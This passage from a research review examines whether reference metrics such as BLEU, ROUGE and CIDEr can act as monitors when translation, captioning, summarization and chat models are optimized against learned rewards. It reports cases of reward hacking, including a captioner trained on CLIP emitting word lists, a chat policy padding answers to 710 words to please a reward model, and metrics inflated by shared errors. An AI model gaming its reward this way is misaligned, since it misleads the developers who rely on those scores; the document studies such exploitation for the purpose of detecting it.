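The experts rated the chosen translations worse than the greedy ones. The chosen translations nevertheless scored higher on MetricX, XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, although the last two come from a different family of metrics than MetricX. Their scores on BLEU, COMET22 and BLEURT were lower, in agreement with the experts. It would have been hard to predict which learned metrics would fail, since COMET22 belongs to the same broad family as XCOMET.

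BLEU fell to between 17.6 and 23.2 whenever a learned metric was used to choose translations, so its success here is less impressive than it looks. The experts found that choosing by a single learned metric generally brought no improvement, so most of these drops correctly signaled that quality had not risen. In the earlier English–German experiment, the same kind of drop was a false alarm.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the systems had changed in the meantime. They think optimizing for a metric improved older models mainly in fluency and style, whereas a model like Gemini is already fluent, so the optimization now mostly does harm through the metric's errors. In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Optimizing for either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL led to a fluent translation that said the item was out of stock. MBR decoding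 with MetricX doesn't use the source sentence, so it can favor an invented detail that appears in many of the samples.

The study's best system chose the translation with the best average rank across several metrics. Experts rated its translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding, probably because the metrics' individual errors partly canceled out. BLEU was one of those metrics, so it can't serve as an independent check on this system.

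A simple model shows why a related monitor can mislead. Let $q$ be the quality of a translation, let the learned reward be $q + e$ and let the monitor be $q + f$, where the errors $e$ and $f$ are unrelated to quality. If all of these are normally distributed, then choosing translations whose reward is higher by $\Delta$ changes average quality and the average monitor score by

$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta_{\text{monitor}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\,\Delta$$

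If both variances are 1 and the reward rises by 2, quality rises by 1. A monitor whose errors are uncorrelated with the reward's also rises by 1. If the monitor shares some of the reward's errors, with a covariance of 0.5, it rises by 1.5 and overstates the improvement. BLEU understates the improvement if the reward favors unusual wording that BLEU penalizes, because the covariance is then negative. With a covariance of −1.5, BLEU falls by 0.5 even though quality has risen.

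BLEU is therefore independent of the reward in that it has no learned parameters and uses no human ratings, but its errors can still be correlated with the reward's. The model describes only mild optimization, because it assumes that higher reward always brings some real quality. The hotel reviews show that this stops being true.

Metrics can share errors when they start from the same pretrained language model, learn from the same human ratings or see the same inputs. Yan and colleagues found that the scores of metrics built on the same pretrained model moved together during training. COMET and UniTE both start from XLM-RoBERTa, and tuning a translation system to COMET raised its UniTE score by about 10%. Many learned metrics also use ratings from the same WMT competitions. A language model's developer faces the same problem if the reward model and the held-out judge share a base model or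 a set of comparisons.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as using the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it, and studies a mild form and a stronger one.

In the mild form of this optimization, a learned metric selects the training data. One study trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 English–Chinese examples from a pool of 10 million. Training on the examples that the metric CometKiwi rated highest, rather than on random ones, raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2 and improved all eight other metrics. Each metric still tended to give the highest score to the model trained on data selected with that metric, so the comparison couldn't show which metric selected the best data. The results do show that BLEU doesn't always fall when developers optimize for a learned metric, and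 broad agreement among unlike metrics is good evidence of a real gain.

The stronger form applied MBR decoding to a translation model, Tower-v2-7B, with 20 samples per sentence. For English–Chinese, choosing translations by COMET raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Choosing by AI judges had similar effects. For Chinese–English, choosing by the judge model Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF, a metric similar to BLEU that counts matching runs of characters, from 49.8 to 47.0.

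Sentence-level results are more informative than these averages. When Pombal and colleagues compared Tower-v2-7B with a version ten times its size, as an example of ordinary improvement, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose the translations, the two metrics did so for about 63%. Many of the remaining sentences scored higher on COMET and lower on chrF, and even those with unchanged chrF tended to score higher on COMET. Choosing by BLEURT, a related metric, distorted COMET in the same way but less strongly.

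MintAdjust is a correction based on this. It learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using systems that nobody optimized for COMET. The predicted score then replaces the actual one for the optimized system. A developer could use the same idea as a monitor, by learning how the reward and the reference metric are normally related and looking for departures. This monitor would share BLEU's problem, though, because a policy that improves by finding better and less common wording will also depart from the normal pattern.

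The 2024 WMT competition provided a test with human ratings. One entry used COMET for MBR decoding and came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to people. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric placed this entry relative to its competitors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ratings:

| Metric | Against all competitors | Against the strongest competitors |
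|---|---|---|
| COMET (used by the entry) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The metric the entry had optimized for still placed it more accurately than chrF did. An independent metric is of little use if it measures translation quality poorly, as metrics based on overlap often do. In the Chinese–English data from Kovacs and colleagues, the correlation ($\tau$) with expert ratings of individual translations was 0.10 for BLEU and 0.34 for XCOMET-XL. Switching to another learned metric didn't help in the 2024 test either, and MintAdjust's advantage is very small.

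As in summarization, a poor result across different systems doesn't show that chrF would be equally poor at comparing checkpoints of one system. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker when a metric shapes a model through training than when it picks the outputs directly. They say the case of preference optimization still needs study and that the human ratings for this are lacking.

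### Overlap metrics at the 2025 competition

By 2025, so many systems used metrics to choose their outputs that the competition's organizers included a warning with their provisional results. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) write in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking may favor systems that rerank their outputs with quality estimation or MBR decoding, and that a ranking based on human evaluation will replace it.

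Overlap metrics then did unexpectedly well in that year's comparison of metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, measured agreement with human rankings of systems on the same 0-to-1 scale, and found 0.789 for chrF, 0.770 for BLEU and 0.709 for COMET22. In a separate analysis of translation systems that climb metrics, they repeated the measurement on a selected set of systems:

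| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |

The choice of systems barely affected chrF and BLEU but greatly affected the learned metrics. chrF's lead over COMET22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. If the selected set leaves out the systems that had optimized for metrics, as the purpose of the analysis implies, those systems account for about four fifths of chrF's lead. This is the best evidence so far that overlap metrics remain more reliable when developers optimize for learned ones. It also fits the simple model above, in which selection inflates the scores of monitors that share the reward's errors.

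Optimization doesn't explain all of that year's results. Metrics based on overlap or embedding similarity also agreed best with human ratings of individual passages, ahead of the learned metrics and general-purpose language models. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that it may come from harder and longer source texts, fewer passages per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality. The result is hard to reconcile with chrF's poor performance in the 2024 test. One analysis covers all pairs of systems and the other covers only pairs that include a single optimized entry, so a developer who had read only one of them would trust chrF too much or too little.

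### Why metrics and rewards should stay separate

*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are nearly the same thing. Both score text and are supposed to agree with human judgment, and both pick up spurious correlations, such as a preference for long or confident answers. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely read each other's work, and less than 10% of citations go from one field to the other.

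Gehrmann illustrates the downside of this with a set of difficult translation comparisons designed for testing reward models. The 2022 metric CometKiwi picked the better English–Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. CometKiwi did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so the case for borrowing from metrics research depends on the task.

In another of Gehrmann's experiments, several language models judged whether a source article supported a summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, whereas human raters agree only 73% of the time. The language models matched the human labels in about 70% to 74% of cases, and two judges with that accuracy would agree only about 60% of the time if they made their mistakes independently. Some of the excess agreement comes from errors in the human labels, which make both models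 look wrong at once, but Gehrmann takes the high agreement as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. Adding a second AI judge from another company as a monitor may therefore provide less independent evidence than one would expect.

Gehrmann argues that the two fields should share methods and data, but that one kind of model can't replace the other because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Gehrmann also warns against a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimizes for. A metric can quickly become a reward. BLEURT came out in 2020, WMT evaluated it the same year, and by 2021 Shu and colleagues were using it as a reward. Metrics that track human judgment better are more attractive as training targets, so the ones that developers don't optimize for are often weaker.

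## Rewards that measure one quality: CLIP for captions and entailment for summaries

Some rewards measure only one quality, such as whether a caption fits its image or whether a summary's claims follow from the article. A policy trained on such a reward can neglect everything else, including grammar and important content. Reference texts are mostly grammatical and usually contain the main content, so a reference metric should have a good chance of detecting this neglect. Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 report both reference metrics and at least some human ratings, so we can use them to check.

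### Captions trained to fit their images

Captioning researchers commonly used the reference metric CIDEr as a reward. It compares a caption $c$ with several reference captions $s_1,\dots,s_m$ of the same image, usually five. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, let $g_n$ be a vector that counts a text's n-grams and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. Then

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(g_n(c),\, g_n(s_j)\big)$$

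The commonly used version also multiplies each comparison by $e^{-(\ell_c-\ell_j)^2/72}$, where $\ell$ is length in words, and scales the result so that good systems often score above 100.

Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, objected that reference captions tend to mention only the most prominent objects. A policy trained to match them learns to leave out the details that distinguish one image from another. Their reward came from CLIP, a model that learned from a huge number of images and texts on the web to give matching pairs similar vectors. With $f(I)$ for the image's vector and $h(c)$ for the caption's,

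$$\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) = 2.5\,\max\big(\cos(f(I),\,h(c)),\,0\big)$$

No reference captions enter this score. Cho and colleagues first trained a policy to predict the reference captions of the COCO dataset and then continued with different rewards, without a KL penalty:

| Reward | BLEU | CIDEr | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference captions only) | 32.5 | 110.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
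| CIDEr | 38.2 | 124.9 | 28.7 | 58.5 | 0.942 | 0.759 |
| CLIP | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.7 | 31.6 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| CLIP and grammar | 16.9 | 71.0 | 24.9 | 47.3 | 0.924 | 0.793 |

(METEOR resembles ROUGE but also gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of a word.)

Training on CLIP alone made the captions ungrammatical. One caption for a picture of an elephant ends with "tree area enclosure motion stance ear stance." CLIP was not trained to model grammar, so a list of words associated with the picture gets a high score.

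To fix this, Cho and colleagues made faulty captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in reference captions, then trained a classifier on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell them from the originals. The new reward was $2\,\text{CLIP-S} + g(c)$, where $g(c)$ is the classifier's probability that the caption is grammatical. The broken captions had gained about 0.10 in CLIP-S, which adds 0.20 to this reward, so producing them now lowers the total if it reduces $g$ by more than 0.20.

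All five reference metrics ranked the repaired policy above the broken one but far below the policies trained on reference captions or CIDEr. But ten annotators who compared captions for 50 images preferred the repaired policy overall. They chose it over the CIDEr-trained policy by 51% to 31%, with the rest ties, and over the policy trained only on reference captions by 49% to 42%.

Cho and colleagues call both preferences strong, but a gap the size of the second would occur by chance about one time in eleven, even if all 500 votes were independent. The second comparison matters more for monitoring because it is with the starting point. If the small improvement is real, the repaired policy's 7.9-point drop in ROUGE-L is a false alarm, even though gaps of that size had seemed fairly reliable for comparing summarizers.

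They didn't collect human ratings of the broken policy. A user study in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (2024) fills the gap by comparing several captioners with the same rival, a newer system called DiCO. More than 50 people judged which caption would be more helpful to someone who can't see the image, and which was more correct in its grammar and content:

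| Captioner | CIDEr | More helpful than DiCO's | More correct than DiCO's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP | 11.2 | 11% | 18% |
| Cho and colleagues, CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 41% | 37% |
| SmallCap | 119.7 | 28% | 36% |
| BLIP-2 | 145.8 | 49% | 49% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the helpfulness figures imply that people would prefer the repaired policy to the broken one about 85% of the time. Combining them with the earlier vote implies that the broken policy would win about 17% of comparisons with the policy trained on reference captions. This second estimate is rough because the two studies used different images and questions, but the alarm about the broken policy was clearly correct.

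CIDEr therefore separated the broken policy from the repaired one, but it did not reliably show how the repaired policy compared with other captioners. SmallCap, which is built on a language model, scored almost 50 points higher than the repaired policy but was less helpful.

### What a low CIDEr score can mean

Length accounts for part of the fall from 110.3 to 11.2. For one picture of an airport, the broken caption has 20 words and the five references have 8 to 11. Under the length factor above, a caption ten words longer than a reference loses three quarters of its credit for matching that reference, even if it is fluent.

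*Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) reports that ShareGPT4V, a model that writes long, fluent descriptions, gets a CIDEr score of 0.0. Even human-written captions score only 87.6, below the 97.2 of a captioner from 2015. The repaired policy's 71.0 looks much less alarming compared with these scores.

A broken policy can also score much higher than 11.2. *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a compressed version of CLIP. Training on its score alone again led to repeated words and chaotic grammar, but the policy still scored 47.2 on CIDEr, compared with 114.5 for a policy trained on CIDEr. Since ShareGPT4V's fluent captions score 0.0, no CIDEr cutoff would separate broken captions from fluent ones in general. A cutoff might still work for checkpoints of one policy if its captions stay about the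 same length.

Other reference metrics barely register this kind of failure. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in a caption with those in the references, so it mostly ignores grammar. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, training with CLIP as the only reward cut CIDEr from 112.4 to 1.1 but SPICE only from 20.5 to 20.0. After this training, 99% of the captions ended with a word that can't end a sentence, such as a preposition. A developer who logged only SPICE would probably have dismissed the drop as noise.

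RefCLIP-S, which averages the CLIP score with a measure of similarity to the references, did even worse. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the broken policy had the highest RefCLIP-S, 1.17, compared with 1.12 for the policy trained on reference captions. A metric that contains the reward isn't an independent check, even if it also uses references.

Cho and colleagues also collected better references by asking five people to write a detailed caption for each of 1,000 images, covering the background, the objects and the relations between them. Against these references, the repaired policy had the highest CIDEr score, 19.3, compared with 13.5 for the policy trained on the original reference captions. CIDEr therefore no longer wrongly flagged the repaired policy, but it also no longer flagged the broken one, which scored 13.9. Longer references probably favor longer captions, whether or not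 the captions are fluent.

A second score on the same data measures how many words from people's descriptions of the background, objects and relations appear in the caption. The broken policy scored higher than the CIDEr-trained one on all three. This score ignores word order and doesn't penalize repetition, and the published code counts "car" as present if the caption contains "carpet."

Counting repeated words works much better. According to *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024), captions from the broken policy average 5.6 repeated words, while those from the repaired policy average 1.5, the same as a comparable captioner trained only on reference captions. This count needs no references and, unlike CIDEr, does not penalize the repaired policy for its different wording.

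N-gram metrics also miss some grammatical failures, including one caused by training on CIDEr. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, training on CIDEr raised the share of captions with an impossible ending from 0.3% to 24.7%. One such caption is "Three people sitting on a bench on a." These endings presumably match word sequences that occur in the middle of many references. BLEU, METEOR and SPICE all rose along with CIDEr, so none of them revealed the problem.

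A reference-based score gave a timely signal when it was used to choose a checkpoint. *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* kept the checkpoint that scored best on a version of the reward that includes references. When the researchers trained on PAC-S, a refined CLIP score, with the same kind of reinforcement learning that Cho and colleagues used, this rule selected the first epoch. After that, the reward kept rising while CIDEr and the reference-based scores fell.

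The same researchers also trained a reward model on about 50,000 captions with human ratings, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. The policy trained on it saw its CIDEr score fall from 126.6 to 57.9, and its CLIP and PAC-S scores also fell. Nobody rated the policy's captions, but better captions would not normally lower the CLIP score, so the drop looks more like exploitation than a change of style. The researchers blame the small amount of rating data.

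Li and colleagues prevented the collapse by making CIDEr half of the reward. The mixed reward gave a CIDEr score of 118.7 and raised their CLIP-type score to 77.7, from 76.3 with CIDEr alone. However, CIDEr is no longer an outside check, because the policy is trained on it.

More recent work also tends to build protection against exploitation into the reward. *CapRL++* (2026) rewards a caption for how accurately questions about an image or video can be answered from it, and penalizes length because padded captions cover more of the answers. *CCCaption* (2026) lists verbosity and severe hallucination among the side effects of reinforcement learning for captioning, and combines a reward for completeness with one for correctness. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) names overlong captions and repeated words as known forms of reward hacking in audio captioning.

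### Summaries trained to follow from their articles

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers of XSum news articles on a reward for factual consistency alone. A classifier estimates the probability $P(x,y)$ that article $x$ *entails* summary $y$, meaning that everything in the summary follows from the article. For each summary, the policy receives

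$$(1-\alpha)\log P(x,y) \;-\; \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where the second term is the usual KL penalty. The ideal policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,P(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 9 with a weak penalty ($\alpha=0.1$) and 4 with a stronger one ($\alpha=0.2$). Therefore, if the classifier gives one summary a 50% probability of being entailed and another 100%, the first becomes 512 times less probable relative to the second under the weak penalty, but only 16 times less probable under the stronger one.

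A policy can exploit such a reward by copying sentences from the article or by writing something so short and vague that it is unlikely to be wrong. Roit and colleagues anticipated both and measured copying and length.

Three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per system. They judged whether the article supported everything in the summary, whether the summary captured the main idea, and whether it was concise. These are the results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters:

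| Policy | ROUGE-1 | Length | Words found in article | Entailed (classifier) | Supported (raters) | Main idea | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 45.3 | 21.7 | 69% | 64% | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Supervised, entailed references only | 43.8 | 20.7 | 69% | 75% | 31% | 61% | 34% |
| Stronger penalty | 44.8 | 20.1 | 72% | 83% | 39% | 71% | 45% |
| Weak penalty | 41.8 | 17.7 | 75% | 95% | 57% | 78% | 61% |

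ROUGE-1 fell for both reward-trained policies, by 0.5 points with the stronger penalty and by 3.6 with the weaker one. Both drops were false alarms, because raters preferred both policies to the supervised model on all three questions. The policy with the weaker penalty was the better of the two, despite its larger drop. Nearly all the summaries remained comprehensible, and the average length of copied passages stayed at about one word, so the policies had not started copying.

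The size of the drop in ROUGE-1 was also a poor guide to quality in another comparison. Supervised training on only classifier-accepted references lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points, three times the drop from reward training with the stronger penalty, without clearly improving the ratings.

The two reward-trained policies differ in sampling temperature as well as penalty. Roit and colleagues used a temperature of 1 with the weak penalty and 0.3 with the stronger one. In their wider set of runs, a weaker penalty and a higher temperature each went with more entailment and lower ROUGE.

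### Lost content or removed fabrications

By a rough estimate from the table, the supervised summaries contain 15.0 words that occur in the article and 6.7 that don't. With the weak penalty these fall to 13.3 and 4.4. Words from outside the article make up 31% of the supervised summaries but account for 58% of the shortening under the weak penalty and 72% under the stronger one. Many of these words belong to harmless paraphrases, but the pattern suggests that the policies mostly removed unsupported material, along with some genuine content.

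Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with the stronger penalty, nearly always from "not entailed" to "entailed." In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13 it had replaced something specific with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. It had changed a claim in 16 cases and substituted a detail in 8. Some summaries changed in several ways.

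Because many XSum references contain fabrications, ROUGE was partly penalizing the policies for no longer making things up. The raters found only 24% of the references fully supported, a lower share than for the supervised model's summaries.

The results on Reddit posts fit this explanation. The classifier accepted 94% of the supervised model's Reddit summaries, and training with the weak penalty raised this to 99%. ROUGE-1 fell only from 36.8 to 36.6, whereas the same training had lowered it by 3.6 points on XSum. There was less fabrication to remove, but the policy also had less reward to gain and so may have changed less overall. These data don't show which of the two kept ROUGE-1 steady.

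The human ratings probably understate the lost content. Raters checked whether the main idea was there, but not whether the summary omitted true, useful secondary details. The question about conciseness even favored omitting them. Flagging the weak-penalty policy was a false alarm based on the qualities the raters judged, but a reader who wanted more detail might disagree.

Increases in the reward tracked the raters' judgments fairly closely at this scale. With the weak penalty, the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 points, and the share of summaries that raters judged to be supported rose by 29. The classifier accepted far too many summaries throughout, but training hardly widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the raters' figure. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as names, numbers and job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of them. ROUGE would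 rarely detect errors this small.

A smaller model did exploit the reward. When Roit and colleagues used the same settings on a model with 220 million parameters, its entailment rate rose while its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. They report neither ROUGE nor human ratings for this run, so we can't tell whether ROUGE would have caught the exploitation.

Whether ROUGE falls when a policy shortens its summaries depends on which words the policy keeps. Suppose the reference and the original summary each have 20 words and share 8, for a ROUGE-1 $F_1$ of 0.40. If the policy cuts the summary to 10 words at random, about 4 still match, and $F_1$ falls to $2\cdot 4/30 = 0.27$. If it keeps the safest and most predictable words, 6 might still match, and $F_1$ would stay at $2\cdot 6/30 = 0.40$. The drop in average length would reveal the problem in either case.

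ROUGE also fell in another study, but the summaries were judged less favorably. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generated pairs of similar summaries and kept the pairs that two automatic factuality metrics ranked the same way. They trained four models on these pairs with DPO, on both XSum and Reddit posts. In all eight cases, two other factuality metrics rose and ROUGE-L fell by between 0.5 and 4.5 points.

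Ye and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the overall quality of the new summaries with that of the starting models' summaries. It preferred the starting model's summaries in seven of the eight cases, and in five of those the margin was unlikely to be due to chance. Its stated reason was that the new summaries were more abstract and left out details. Ye and colleagues consider some of those details unnecessary, so ChatGPT may have favored longer summaries. If its preferences are used in place of human judgment, seven of the eight falls in ROUGE-L would count as correct alarms, but the raters in the 2023 experiment had welcomed a similar loss of detail.

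The size of the fall in ROUGE-L was again misleading, because the new summaries did better where it fell most. They won 44% to 51% of the comparisons in the four cases where it fell by 2.5 points or more, but only 39% to 43% in the other four, where it fell by less than a point. The large falls came from two older models, BART and GPT-J, whose factuality scores improved most. Llama 3.2 and a small DeepSeek model were already more factual on XSum and had less to gain, so the lost detail may have outweighed the improvement.

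## Instruction following scored against strong references

In the experiments so far, the references were mostly Reddit posts, news highlights or short captions, and a policy could often improve by moving away from them. Chang and colleagues studied general instruction following, and many of their references came from strong language models. These conditions are much better for reference metrics, and the results are the strongest case for using them.

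### Agreement with chatbot users

The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues left out ties and very short or long texts, sampled 1,000 of the remaining votes, and dropped 100 prompts that fit no category. Nine language models then answered the other 900 prompts, and these answers served as references. Some models refused some prompts, which left 889. The table gives the share of votes in which the answer with the higher score was the one the user had chosen:

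| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Picking the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

Chang and colleagues' introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, and the version they prepared for publication in October 2025 still contains both figures. BLEU is only slightly behind with either figure. With 889 votes, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap between BLEU and the smaller reward model could be due to chance.

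Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five. But Claude's reference, which they added fourth, gives more than 72% agreement on its own, so the other four add about two points at most. The quality of the references matters more than the number. With references from a half-billion-parameter model, BLEU did worse than counting words.

BLEU can capture formatting as well as shared vocabulary. One prompt asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and required the answer in JSON, a structured data format. Both chatbots correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON. Its answer scored 8.7 on BLEU and the other scored 2.7, because the reference was also in JSON. With a single reference written by Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did.

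BLEU agreed less with users when the references were much longer than the chatbots' answers. Across the models that wrote references, this difference in length had a correlation of −0.78 with BLEU's agreement with users. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were only 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in longer texts outweigh the useful ones.

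The brevity penalty probably contributes too. Suppose two answers match the reference equally well, but one is 10% longer. If the reference is 4.5 times as long as the shorter answer, the penalty gives the longer answer a BLEU score 51% higher. If the reference is 1.6 times as long, the advantage is 16%. BLEU therefore behaves more like a rule that picks the longer answer when references are much longer than the answers.

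Chang and colleagues also compared the methods on 18,219 votes, using only Claude's references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look very different. A developer who monitors a general chatbot with one average BLEU score would be averaging in prompts where the score is uninformative.

### Why combining BLEU with a reward model matters

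Chang and colleagues also put BLEU and a reward model's score on a common scale and averaged them. The average agreed with users more often than either score alone. Averaging wouldn't help if the two scores made the same mistakes, so BLEU must correct some of the reward model's errors, as a monitor has to do.

How different do the errors have to be? Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the correlations of the two scores with users' preferences, and $r$ their correlation with each other. The correlation of the average with users' preferences is then

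$$\frac{\rho_1+\rho_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

If scores and preferences are roughly normally distributed, agreement of 76.7% and 72% corresponds to correlations of about 0.74 and 0.64. The average beats the reward model alone as long as $r$ is below roughly 0.7. Unrelated errors would give an $r$ of about 0.47, so the result rules out nearly identical errors but allows considerable overlap.

The agreement rates also give a rough idea of what a disagreement between the two scores is worth. If BLEU (with five references) and the smaller reward model disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, then BLEU is right in

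$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.767-0.742}{2d}$$

of those disagreements. That is 42% if they disagree on 15% of pairs, and 47% if they disagree on 37%, which is what unrelated errors would produce. The reward model is wrong on 23% of pairs overall, so a disagreement with BLEU would nearly double the chance that it is wrong about a particular pair. None of the summarization results offered this much encouragement for a monitor.

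### From pairs of answers to a training run

A training run differs from this test mostly in ways that make monitoring harder. The votes date from 2023, and the strong models that wrote the references are from 2024 and 2025, so most of the chatbots were weaker than the reference writers. The answer closer to the reference was therefore likely to be better. Similarity to the reference is a less reliable sign of quality once a policy catches up with its references. The result for the half-billion-parameter model shows how badly BLEU can do when the references are worse than the answers.

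This affects some developers more than others. Someone who trains a small model can buy references from a much stronger one, but a laboratory that trains the strongest model available has to pay experts to write them or use much more computation on each reference than on an ordinary answer.

The paired answers also came from different chatbots, and Chang and colleagues had removed the ties. Successive checkpoints are usually closer in quality than different chatbots are, and in summarization the metrics were much less accurate when the summaries were close in quality. A monitor has the advantage of averaging over thousands of prompts, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent penalty on the policy's new style.

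Most importantly, none of the answers came from a policy trained to exploit the reward model. Such training steers a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, whereas ordinary answers are not selected for the reward model's errors. BLEU corrects some of the errors on ordinary answers, but whether it corrects those that a policy exploits depends on the weakness involved.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, provide an example of such a weakness. They trained the 3-billion-parameter chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions, using a different reward for each policy. One of the rewards was a general-purpose reward model. That policy's reward rose along with the length of its answers, which reached the limit of 1,024 tokens by step 60. GPT-4 rated all the test answers from 1 to 5,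 and four of the researchers rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Policy | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Trained on the reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Trained on ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Trained on BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Supervised training on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

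The reward and the AI judge's rating both rose while human ratings fell, so this is a clear case of exploitation. Li and colleagues don't report ROUGE or BLEU for this policy, but the response lengths allow a guess. Responses in their datasets average 185 words. Suppose the starting model's answers share 70 words with a reference of that length. To keep the same ROUGE-1 $F_1$ at 710 words, the new answers would have to share about 165 words with it, which is very unlikely. So $F_1$ would almost certainly have fallen, and BLEU probably would have too. ROUGE recall would probably have risen and so missed the problem. BLEU might also have missed it if the references had been as long as Gemini's, since the brevity penalty would then have favored the longer answers. A word count would have caught the problem regardless of the references.

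### BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues went on to train policies on BLEU. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt (eight in this case) and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The prompts were the 5,000 from a pool of 50,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written about 45% of the references in the pool, and language models the rest. For comparison, the team trained other policies on the smaller reward model and on the references directly. These are average scores on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

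| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

Training on BLEU improved all three models and came close to training on the reward model. Random rewards gave the larger Qwen model a score of only 35.3 and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU and not just from the training procedure. But supervised training for the same number of steps did about as well as training on BLEU, or better. This makes sense if a BLEU reward mostly teaches the policy to imitate good references.

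Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. One annotator judged the BLEU-trained policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favor, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's policy outright in the remaining 47.5%. Agreement between the two was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34). The results fit the claim that the policies are about equally good, but they would also fit a moderate difference in either direction.

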